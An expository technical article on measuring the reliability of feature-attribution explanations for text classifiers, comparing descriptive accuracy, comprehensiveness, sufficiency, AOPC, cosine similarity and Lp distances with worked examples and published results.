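# Descriptive accuracy, cosine similarity and Lp distances as measures of explanation reliability in text classifiers

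## Attribution vectors and what makes an explanation reliable

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. They give each part of the input a numerical score for how much it pushed the model towards or away from that prediction. In text classification, where a model sorts texts into classes such as positive and negative reviews, the parts are words, and the scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the sentence.

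Different attribution methods often give different scores for the same prediction, and a heatmap alone doesn't show which is right, so researchers have looked for ways to measure explanations. One way, called descriptive accuracy, is to delete the highest-scored words and record how the prediction changes. Another is to compare two lists of scores, such as those from before and after a small edit to the text, using cosine similarity or an Lp distance. The usefulness of these measures depends on where the scores come from and on what one means by a reliable explanation.

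### From a text to a list of scores

A text classifier first splits its input into tokens. A token may be a whole word or, in most neural models, a piece of one, such as "heart" and "warming" from "heartwarming". The model turns the tokens into numbers and computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. It then converts the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of the positive class is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This curve, the sigmoid, is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. Raising z from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the probability, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. "The class score" can mean either the logit or the probability, and the choice affects every explanation of the score.

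An attribution vector is the list of scores, one per word or token, that an explanation method assigns to a text for one prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines each score as the contribution of one input feature to the prediction relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of any signal. A positive score counts towards the predicted class and a negative score against it. When a tokenizer has split a word, practitioners commonly add up the scores of its pieces.

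### How the common methods compute the scores

The gradient method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each input, which measures how fast the score changes when the input changes slightly. A neural model represents each token by an embedding, often several hundred numbers long, so each token has several hundred derivatives, and a sum or a norm reduces them to one attribution score. A common variant, gradient × input, first multiplies each derivative by the input value. Both methods can miss an input's contribution where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

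Integrated Gradients, their own method, avoids this by averaging the derivatives along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. A feature's score is that average times the difference between its values in the input and in the baseline. For text, they recommend an embedding of zeros as the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the text and on the baseline, a property called completeness. Using 20 to 300 steps along the line usually approximates the average to within 5 per cent.

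LIME does not need access to the model's internals. It removes random words from the text, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). The coefficients of that linear model are the scores. The user sets the maximum number of words that can receive a score.

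SHAP scores words using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A word's SHAP value is the average change in the class score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, for a given definition of the model's output when words are missing, SHAP values are the only additive scores that satisfy three conditions they consider desirable. Computing the values exactly requires the model's output on every subset of the words, and a twenty-word text has over a million subsets. Their Kernel SHAP method therefore estimates the values by a weighted regression, in practice using a sample of the subsets.

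Gradients and Integrated Gradients involve no random sampling, so the same model, text and settings give the same vector every time. LIME and Kernel SHAP sample randomly, so two runs can give different vectors. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) explained the same inputs three times and measured how much the top-scored features overlapped between runs. Their classifiers detected malware and software vulnerabilities, so the features were items such as program instructions and permissions. The two gradient-based methods had an overlap of 1.000 throughout. On three of the four classifiers, the overlap was between 0.446 and 0.480 for LIME and between 0.257 and 0.440 for SHAP. On the fourth, whose inputs contained up to 520,000 instructions, it was 0.040 for LIME and 0.007 for SHAP.

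Ribeiro and colleagues expected the distance weights to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but on these inputs the weights did not. However, Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME only 500 samples per explanation, which is very few for an input of that size. A four-word review has only sixteen subsets, so one can try them all. The figures are therefore a reason to rerun a sampling method and check how much its results vary, but they can't be used to predict the variation on short texts. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but no more accurate.

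### A model with a known answer

Take a bag-of-words sentiment model, one that registers which words occur in a text and ignores their order. Its logit weights are 2.0 for "warm", 1.5 for "funny", 0.5 for "moving" and 0.0 for "film", and it adds a constant, the bias, of −1. For the text "warm funny moving film" the logit is

2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.0 − 1 = 3.0,

and the probability of the positive class is 0.953. An empty text leaves only the bias, which gives a logit of −1 and a probability of 0.269.

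In this model each word adds its weight to the logit and does nothing else. Take out "warm" and the logit drops by 2.0, whether or not "funny" is still there. The exact attribution vector is therefore

A = (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0),

and its entries add up to 4.0, the distance from −1 to 3.0. The methods agree on it. Gradient × input returns A, and so do Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the empty text as the reference. LIME returns it too, provided that it fits the logit, may score all four words and works without a penalty on large coefficients.

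A depends on two choices, however, one of which is the reference. For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If "warm" occurs in a tenth of the reviews in a reference collection, its score is 2.0 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8. This is slightly below the weight of 2.0 because the word's average value in the collection is above zero.

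The other choice is the logit. LIME in its original form explains the probability, and on the probability the methods part company even for this tiny model:

| Score explained, and method | warm | funny | moving | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, every method above | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Probability, gradient × input | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.023 | 0.0 |
| Probability, Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.256 | 0.085 | 0.0 |
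| Probability, SHAP | 0.351 | 0.254 | 0.078 | 0.0 |

The words keep the same ranking, but the sizes of their attributions change. Gradient × input gives small numbers because the sigmoid is nearly flat at a logit of 3. The other two rows each add up, within rounding, to 0.684, the difference between 0.269 and 0.953. They divide this total differently, though neither contains an error. Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the weights. SHAP averages each word's effect over the orders in which the words can be added, and because the sigmoid is curved, the effect of adding "moving" depends on which words are already present.

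### Why real classifiers have no such vector

Going back to the logit doesn't help with a neural classifier, because its logit is not a sum of separate word effects. "Not" in front of "funny" has an effect that neither word has alone, and there is no single correct way to divide that effect between them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function x₁ · x₂, where both inputs equal 1. Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives the second input all the credit when the baseline is (1, 0). Both vectors are correct for the same model and prediction, because each explains the change from a different baseline.

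Attribution methods can disagree even when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, since x₁ limits the output, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems fair.

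Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that checking an explanation against a ground truth would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, and people want explanations because they lack that knowledge. Their review sorts the evaluation metrics of 362 publications into 41 groups. Only two groups use a known rationale, which comes either from synthetic data or from a model simple enough to read, like the one above. Synthetic data are a weaker substitute than they seem, because the person who built the dataset knows which rule generated the labels, but the trained network may have learned a different one.

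When a heatmap highlights an absurd word, it is also hard to tell whether the method has failed or the model really depends on that word. Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished between errors in the method, errors in the model and side effects of altering the input, so they turned to axioms. Axioms exclude some bad methods, but more than one method can still satisfy them, as the min example shows.

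### What "reliable" can mean

Without an answer key, people have asked for several different things under the name of reliability. Four of them need separate names.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did on a given input. The vector A is faithful to the four-word model's logit. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information. Researchers still disagree about exactly what faithfulness requires.

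Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human. It is easy to mistake for faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider this mistake dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a sensible-sounding explanation that is unrelated to how the model made the prediction. They argue that human raters cannot solve this problem, because people who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

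An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily reliable either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and do better at their task, even though the heatmaps did not show what the model had used.

An implausible explanation can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". No human would accept these words as reasons, but "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was implausible because the classifier had learned to rely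 on words unrelated to either topic. A rater who marked it down for implausibility would have discarded useful evidence of this flaw.

Stability is how little an explanation changes between repeated runs on the same text, or when the text changes in ways that should not matter, such as a corrected typo. The literature often separates these two cases. Warnecke and colleagues use "stability" only for repeated runs on the same input, while Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish consistency across repeated runs from continuity across similar inputs. A method can be consistent without being continuous. Integrated Gradients, for example, is perfectly consistent by construction, but its vector may still change substantially when a synonym replaces a word.

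Robustness is the stability of an explanation in the worst case, when someone searches for the change that disturbs it most. A method might remain stable under a hundred random typos but fail on one substitution that an attacker found after trying thousands. Warnecke and colleagues therefore call a method robust if an adversary cannot decouple the scores from the prediction.

An explanation method can be stable and robust without being faithful. For example, a method could give the first word of every text a score of 1 and all other words 0. Its attribution vector changes only when the number of words changes, so it is about as stable and robust as a method can be. But for the text "film warm funny moving", it gives the highest score to "film", the only word with no effect on the classifier's output.

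The three measures differ in what they need as input, and this already limits which property each can speak to:

- Descriptive accuracy takes a text, its attribution vector and the model, which it queries again after removing the k highest-scored words.
- Cosine similarity takes two attribution vectors.
- An Lp distance takes two attribution vectors.

If the classifier is replaced while the attribution vectors stay fixed, descriptive accuracy will generally change, but cosine similarity and Lp distances cannot. Descriptive accuracy is therefore the only one of the three that bears directly on faithfulness. The term is ambiguous, since Jacovi and Goldberg list it among those that earlier authors used for faithfulness itself, whereas Warnecke and colleagues use it for the specific deletion procedure. Cosine similarity and Lp distances can measure stability, and they can also measure robustness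 if someone has done the necessary search. None of the three measures plausibility, because none involves a human reader.

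## Measuring descriptive accuracy by removing words

If a classifier relied on certain words, its score for the predicted class should fall once those words are gone. Descriptive accuracy (DA) turns this expectation into a number. Warnecke and colleagues define it for a model f, an input x and the class c that the model originally predicted:

DAₖ(x, f) = f(x | x₁ = 0, …, xₖ = 0)_c

Here x₁ to xₖ are the k features with the highest attribution scores, and the subscript c denotes the score for class c. DAₖ is the model's score for its original class when these k features are missing.

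A lower DAₖ indicates a better explanation, although the name suggests the opposite. A low score means that the removed words carried much of the evidence for the prediction. If DAₖ stays high, the model relied little on those words, so the explanation ranked the wrong words highest.

Descriptive accuracy also has an older, broader meaning. Murdoch and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define it as the degree to which an interpretation method objectively captures the relationships a model has learned. This definition sets a goal without specifying how to measure it, and higher accuracy is better. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) measures this broader quality by splitting it into trueness and stability, following an international standard for the accuracy of measurements. By that definition, an unstable explanation is inaccurate. The deletion procedure,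 however, computes DA from a single attribution vector, so the result does not depend on what a second run would produce.

### From a ranking to a curve

To compute DA, we run the classifier on the full text and note which class it predicts. We then remove the word with the highest attribution, then the second highest as well, and so on, recording the score of the originally predicted class after each removal. We keep the ranking from the full text throughout, because new attributions for the shortened text would explain a different input.

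For "warm funny moving film" and its exact attribution vector A = (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0), the procedure gives these values:

| k | Word removed | Words left | Logit | DAₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | warm funny moving film | 3.0 | 0.953 |
| 1 | warm | funny moving film | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| 2 | funny | moving film | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| 3 | moving | film | −1.0 | 0.269 |
| 4 | film | none | −1.0 | 0.269 |

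At k = 2 the prediction changes to negative, with a probability of 0.622. Mistakenly recording the highest class probability at each step, instead of the probability of the originally predicted class, would give 0.953, 0.731, 0.622, 0.731 and 0.731. That curve rises just after removing the words chosen by the explanation has changed the prediction.

For more than one text, the plot shows the average DAₖ over the texts at each k. The area under the curve summarizes the plot in one number, and again lower is better. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 and straight lines join the points, the area for A is 0.497.

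An explainer that returns (0, 0, 0, 1) for every four-word text is perfectly stable. But it ranks "film" highest, so that word is removed first and DA₁ stays at 0.953. A single deletion is therefore enough to show that the explanation is inaccurate.

The explainer gives the other three words a score of zero, so the rest of its curve depends on how the software breaks the tie. Removing them from left to right, starting with "warm", gives an area of 0.668, while removing them from right to left, the worst possible order, gives 0.805. Such ties are common with LIME, whose users cap the number of words that can receive a score. It is safer to stop the curve at the last word with a non-zero score, or to break ties at random and average the results.

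DA also depends only on the order of the attribution scores. Doubling every entry of A leaves the curve unchanged, and so does replacing A with any of the probability-based vectors computed earlier for the same text. Another measure, infidelity, does depend on the sizes of the scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes it as the average squared gap between the change in the classifier's output that the attributions predict for an alteration and the change that actually occurs. If the alterations are single-word removals and the output is the logit, A has an infidelity of 0, and doubling A raises it to 1.625.

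### Choices that move the curve

The rule for removing a word, called the removal operator, can change the result so much that it needs separate discussion. Several other choices also affect the result, even when the operator is the same.

One choice is whether to rank words by signed score or by absolute size. Suppose the model also has a weight of −1.8 for "slow". The text "warm funny slow film" then has a logit of 0.7, a positive probability of 0.668 and the exact attribution vector (2.0, 1.5, −1.8, 0.0). Ranking by signed score removes "warm" and "funny" first, which gives a DA₂ of 0.057. Ranking the same vector by absolute size removes "warm" and "slow" first, which gives a DA₂ of 0.622, because deleting "slow" removes evidence against the predicted class.

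Signed ranking suits DA because DA tracks support for one class. Absolute ranking suits measures that count a change in either direction, such as the prediction gap that Shanklin and colleagues also describe, which averages the absolute change in the score. Some explanations allow only absolute ranking because their scores have no sign. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out that taking the norm of a gradient discards its sign. A gradient heatmap built that way can place "slow" near the top without showing whether the word supports or opposes the class.

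Even a correct signed ranking can produce a curve that rises at the end. In the example, the last deletion removes "slow" and raises the probability from 0.057 to 0.269. Evaluators often stop well before that point. Samek and colleagues removed only the first 100 regions of each image, about 15.7 per cent of its area.

The shape of the curve depends on whether it plots the probability or the logit. In the table above, removing "warm" lowers the logit by 2.0 and removing "funny" lowers it by 1.5, but the probability falls by 0.222 and then by 0.354. The less important word causes the larger drop because the sigmoid is steeper near a logit of 0. When the prediction is very confident, with a logit of 8, removing a word of weight 2.0 lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9975. The average curve over many such texts can therefore look flat even when the explanations are good. Using the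 logit avoids this problem, but the logit has no fixed range, so a few texts with very large logits can dominate the average.

The evaluator must also choose how many words to remove. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) tried both a fixed number and a percentage in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Average text length ranges from 16 tokens in one dataset to 4,761 in another, so removing ten tokens takes out well over half of a typical text in the first and about 0.2 per cent in the second. Percentages make the two more comparable, although 1 per cent of 16 tokens is less than one token and must be rounded. For the fixed number, DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the evidence that people had marked in each dataset, while the explanation determined which words to remove.

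Finally, the curve needs a baseline. Deleting words in any order damages a text, and some classifiers react strongly to any damage, so a random order shows how much of the fall comes from deletion itself. Averaged over all 24 possible orders, the curve for "warm funny moving film" runs 0.953, 0.856, 0.701, 0.500, 0.269, with an area of 0.667. A's area of 0.497 is clearly better. The constant explainer's area of 0.668, with ties broken from left to right, is no better than chance.

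Explanation methods sometimes fail this comparison. Samek and colleagues found that gradient heatmaps did worse than a random order on one of their three image datasets. They suggest that these images differed from the network's training images, which would make the gradients a poor guide there.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the area over the curve

Much of the literature on text classifiers reports the same experiment under other names. Write p(x) for the probability of the originally predicted class, R for the k highest-scored words, and x∖R for the text without them. DeYoung and colleagues define

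comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R)

where p(R) is the probability when the model sees only the words in R. With the same score and removal operator, comprehensiveness is simply DA₀ − DAₖ. High values are good, and a negative value means that the model became more confident without the words. For A at k = 2, it is 0.953 − 0.378 = 0.575.

Sufficiency measures how much the predicted probability drops when the chosen words are kept and all the others are removed. Low values are good because they mean that the chosen words nearly reproduce the prediction by themselves. "Warm funny" alone gives a probability of 0.924, so its sufficiency is about 0.03. This value lies on the DA curve for the reversed ranking, which removes the lowest-ranked words first, and not on the original DA curve.

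The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) comes from Samek and colleagues, who averaged the drops along the whole sequence of removals:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [p(x) − p(x∖Rₖ)], summed from k = 0 to L

Here Rₖ contains the top k words and L is the last step. AOPC equals DA₀ minus the mean of DA₀ to DA_L, so a high AOPC corresponds to a low DA curve. For A with L = 4, AOPC is 0.433. All explanations of one prediction start from the same DA₀, so ranking them by AOPC gives the same order as ranking them by mean DA. The area under the DA curve, with its points joined by straight lines, gives the two endpoints half weight, so it can produce a slightly different order if the curve stops early.

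DeYoung and colleagues adapted AOPC to texts of different lengths by removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and averaging the results. They computed the same average for sufficiency. However, the abbreviation is not used consistently. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) uses AOPC for the average drop over a set of texts at a single percentage, which is mean comprehensiveness at that percentage. Because this score isn't averaged across percentages, it can't be compared with an AOPC that is.

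The movie-review results in *ERASER* show the measures at work on an ordinary text classifier, a BERT model with a recurrent layer on top that reached an F1 score of 0.970. These are the averaged versions, and the random row is the mean of ten runs:

| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
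| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

All three methods beat the random order on both measures, and LIME ranks first on both. Gradients do better than attention weights on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. The margins are small, so this reversal could be due to noise.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur without any noise. They construct a four-feature model in which adding a feature never lowers the score, and the score on the full input can be scaled to 1. Removing features 2 and 3 lowers the score by 0.75, while removing 3 and 4 lowers it by 0.95, so the second pair is more comprehensive. Yet keeping only 2 and 3 lowers the score by 0.65, while keeping only 3 and 4 lowers it by 0.70, so the first pair is more sufficient. The features in their model interact. A reversal can't happen in the four-word sentiment model, because both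 measures depend only on the total weight of the chosen words, so the pair with the larger total is both more comprehensive and more sufficient.

DeYoung and colleagues observed that explanation methods differ little from random rankings when the model performs poorly. On a dataset of clinical-trial reports, where the model's F1 score was only 0.429, comprehensiveness was 0.006 for LIME, −0.002 for attention and −0.001 for the random order. Gradients did somewhat better at 0.046. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and did not claim that their metrics were the best available. Both metrics are nevertheless widely adopted, according to *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explainable language models by Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025).

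### Six methods on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues introduced their version of DA to compare explanation methods for security software. They tested gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and LEMNA. LRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and keeps its total constant. LEMNA, designed for security, fits a mixture of linear models to the classifier's outputs on altered inputs.

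How they removed features depended on each system's input. Drebin+ detects Android malware from features such as permissions and network addresses, and Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 document properties. For both, they set the selected features to 0. For DAMD, which processes the raw instructions of Android apps, they replaced each selected instruction with one that does nothing. For VulDeePecker, which detects vulnerabilities in 50-token snippets of C and C++ code, they replaced the selected tokens with embeddings of zeros.

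The areas under the average DA curves were as follows, with lower values better:

| System | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LIME | Gradients | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.580 | 0.472 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.213 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.919 | 0.858 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.571 | 0.856 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

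Warnecke and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients is the best method across all the datasets, with an average advantage over the others of up to 48 per cent, the largest being over SHAP. They attribute the advantage of Integrated Gradients and the other methods in its group to their access to the network's internals, which LIME, SHAP and LEMNA lack.

The last row matters most for text classification because VulDeePecker reads a sequence of tokens. The general conclusion is weakest there. LIME has the lowest area, 0.571 against 0.574 for Integrated Gradients, but without a measure of spread, a difference of 0.003 doesn't justify preferring either. Plain gradients also have access to the model's internals, yet they did almost as badly as SHAP. On Drebin+ and Mimicus+, they were nearly level with Integrated Gradients, so a ranking of methods on one kind of input may not hold for another.

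Two methods can have nearly equal areas but highlight different tokens. Warnecke and colleagues show a code snippet that copies too much data into a buffer. Integrated Gradients highlights an earlier call that fills a block of memory. LIME highlights the copying call, where the error is, and scores the earlier call as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would probably find LIME's explanation more plausible, but only further queries to the model could show which call its prediction depended on.

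Without a random-order baseline, the comparison cannot show whether SHAP's 0.869 on VulDeePecker is better than chance. The result also dates from 2019 and comes from a recurrent network. It supports testing LIME and Integrated Gradients side by side on a modern text classifier, but gives little reason to expect them to tie again.

### When accuracy stays flat or rises

In *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, Arreche and Abdallah (2025) later adopted the criteria of Warnecke and colleagues but changed what DA measures. They explained neural networks that sort network traffic into normal activity and types of attack. They added up each feature's scores over many samples to rank the features globally, then left out the top features in both training and testing and plotted the network's overall accuracy. Their curve therefore shows the accuracy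 of a series of newly trained models on a whole dataset, whereas the original DA measures one fixed model's score for one prediction.

On one dataset, accuracy fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 as Arreche and Abdallah removed the features that Integrated Gradients and LRP had ranked highest. On another, CICIDS-2017, accuracy stayed the same or rose when they removed LRP's top features. They suggest that all 78 features may contribute almost equally. Other possible explanations they mention are overfitting, which is more likely with so many features, and hidden relationships among the features that keep accuracy high when some are missing.

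The last suggestion seems the most convincing. The dataset's main features include both the standard deviation and the variance of packet length, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a network trained without one can learn the same thing from the other. The idea that the features contribute equally fits the evidence less well. Accuracy on the same dataset did fall, from about 0.85 to 0.79, when features were removed using the rankings from Integrated Gradients and from DeepLift, a method related to LRP. LRP's global ranking may also have been poor there, since adding up signed scores can give a low rank to a feature that counts strongly for some predictions and strongly against others.

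Redundancy can also flatten the original kind of DA curve, which involves no retraining. Suppose a classifier gives a review the same high positive score whether it contains "superb", "masterpiece" or both. Deleting either word from a review that contains both leaves the score unchanged. An attribution vector that correctly ranks these two words highest then has the same DA₁ as one that ranks "film" highest, and the difference does not appear until k = 2.

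## How the choice of removal changes the descriptive accuracy result

Descriptive accuracy measures how a classifier's score changes when certain words are absent. But neural classifiers have no input that simply means "absent", so the evaluator has to choose a replacement for each removed word.

For the bag-of-words sentiment model, the choice of removal hardly matters. Deleting "warm" lowers the logit by 2.0, and so does replacing it with any placeholder that has a weight of zero. A transformer such as BERT also uses word positions and neighbouring words, so two removal operators can give different scores for the same removed word.

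### What the classifier receives

These are the usual operators, applied to the first word of "warm funny moving film":

| Removal operator | What the classifier receives | What it takes an absent word to be |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "funny moving film" | a word that nobody wrote |
| Mask token | a mask token, then "funny moving film" | a hidden word |
| Unknown-word token | an unknown-word token, then the rest | a word outside the vocabulary |
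| Padding token | a padding token, then the rest | filler |
| Zero embedding | a vector of zeros, then the rest | an input without any signal |
| Sampled replacement | for example "very funny moving film" | any word that would fit there |

Each way of removing words has side effects. Deletion moves the remaining words together, which can change their meaning, as when "not funny" becomes "funny". A mask token keeps the gap open, but BERT was pretrained to predict masked words from their context, so it may partly restore the removed words. GPT-2 has neither a mask token nor a padding token, so *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) replaced removed words with GPT-2's end-of-text token, which has its own meaning.

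Sundararajan and colleagues recommended zero embeddings as the baseline for text. Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, consider them meaningless for text and use special tokens instead, although a black image is a sensible baseline for pictures.

Sampled replacements read naturally, but they can restore some of the evidence that was removed. Suppose a language model replaces "warm" with a neutral word half the time and with equally strong praise otherwise. The average DA₁ is then 0.842, compared with 0.731 for deletion, although the classifier and the explanation are the same.

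Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, give an example from a real classifier. The text is "The beautiful images and solemn words", and Integrated Gradients ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. As words disappear in order of attribution, the probability of the positive class changes as follows:

| Words removed | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
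| 1 | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 94.6% |

The AOPC over these steps is 0.082 with the unknown-word token and 0.040 with deletion, so the same explanation scores about twice as high with the token. Both curves rise again after the third removal. When only "words" is left, the classifier still gives the positive class a probability of about 95 per cent. It seems to favour the positive class when the input is almost empty, and no ranking of the words could lower the end of the curve.

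### Making each of three methods win

If the operator merely raised or lowered every method's score, comparisons between methods would survive. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested whether they do. They trained a BERT classifier on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, and explained its predictions with three methods that handle absent words differently:

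- Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time and uses the change in the output as that word's score.
- Marg replaces the word with candidates proposed by BERT and averages the outputs, weighting each candidate by its likelihood.
- HEDGE scores a group of words by replacing all the other words with padding tokens and measuring how far the prediction lies from the boundary between the classes.

Ju and colleagues then altered 20 per cent of the words in each sentence and computed AOPC, here the average drop in probability, and the area under the deletion curve (AUC). They computed both measures when deleting the words and when replacing them with samples from BERT. In a third version, they padded the words that each method had ranked as unimportant.

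| Method | AOPC, deletion (higher is better) | AUC, deletion (lower is better) | AOPC, replacement (higher is better) | AUC, replacement (lower is better) | AOPC, unimportant words padded (higher is better) | AUC, unimportant words padded (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | **0.526** | 0.378 | 0.666 | 0.935 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.588 | **0.391** | **0.617** | 0.928 | 0.874 |
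| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 | **0.978** | **0.984** |

Leave-one-out scores highest when the test deletes words, and Marg scores highest when the test replaces them. Each does best when the test alters the text in the way most like the method's own. Ju and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can make any of the three methods score highest by choosing how to alter the text.

The table supports this for leave-one-out and Marg, though the AOPC gap under replacement is only 0.013 and is reported without a measure of spread. HEDGE ranks last in all four columns where the test alters the important words, and first only when the test keeps those words and pads the rest. That test is closer to a sufficiency test than to a deletion test with a different operator. The experiment therefore shows that changing the operator alone can swap the ranks of leave-one-out and Marg, and that also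 changing what the test measures can move HEDGE to first place.

### Is a deletion test just another attribution method?

Ju and colleagues argue that this pattern arises because deletion tests work the same way as some attribution methods. Both assign importance to a set of words by removing them and measuring the change in the output. When the test deletes a single word, it is identical to leave-one-out. In their view, the evaluator is therefore comparing one attribution method with another and interpreting the similarity as faithfulness.

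When only one word is removed, no method can beat leave-one-out on DA₁, because leave-one-out by definition ranks first the word whose deletion lowers the score most. Its top DA₁ result is therefore not evidence of its quality.

The identity no longer holds when two or more words are removed. In the earlier example of a review with both "superb" and "masterpiece", either of which is enough for the full score, leave-one-out gives both words a score of zero and so ranks neither above "film". A method that ranks both at the top gets a lower DA₂, so it does better on the deletion test than leave-one-out, which the test supposedly duplicates.

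The same thing happens with real models. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited small language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of options without generating any text. The faithfulness tests used 100 texts and the smallest of these models, which has 0.8 billion parameters. In one task, e-SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, it sorts synthetic notes about emergency patients by urgency. Comprehensiveness, averaged over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, was as follows:

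| Method | e-SNLI, deletion | e-SNLI, mask | Triage, deletion | Triage, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.526 | 0.433 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 | 0.464 | 0.406 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 | 0.453 | 0.426 |
| Kernel SHAP on the logit | 0.664 | 0.598 | 0.446 | 0.400 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.297 | 0.056 | 0.111 |

Leave-one-out uses the same removal operator as the deletion test, yet it does worse than the three methods that remove many different combinations of words, which Delaunay calls coalition methods. These methods presumably do better because they measure the effect of removing several words together.

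Ju and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers should not use these tests to compare attribution methods at all, because nobody can show that one way of altering the text is the faithful one. This conclusion is too strong. A drop from 0.95 to 0.38 after two deletions is a fact about the classifier, whatever the procedure is called. If deletion, masking and replacement all rank method A ahead of method B, that ranking doesn't depend on the operator. If they disagree, the ranking holds only for the operator used, and it is misleading to call a method "more faithful" without naming that operator.

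Delaunay's comparison partly holds when masking replaces deletion. Masking lowers comprehensiveness for every real method (from 0.664 to 0.598 for logit-based Kernel SHAP on e-SNLI), but the coalition methods still score higher than leave-one-out. The order among the coalition methods is less certain. On the triage notes, a small sample, LIME leads by 0.011 with deletion and Kernel SHAP leads by 0.020 with masking.

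### Texts unlike any the model has met

The random row in Delaunay's table moves in the opposite direction. Masking randomly chosen words lowers the probability by 0.297 on e-SNLI, while deleting them lowers it by only 0.195. Delaunay cites the real methods' lower scores under masking as confirmation that mask tokens confuse these models, which were not pretrained with such a token. The random row is better evidence for that claim, because random words are no more important when masked than when deleted. The extra drop therefore probably comes from the mask token itself. Masking also shrinks the differences that the test is meant to detect. The lead of logit-based Kernel SHAP over a random order falls from 0.469 with deletion to 0.301 with masking.

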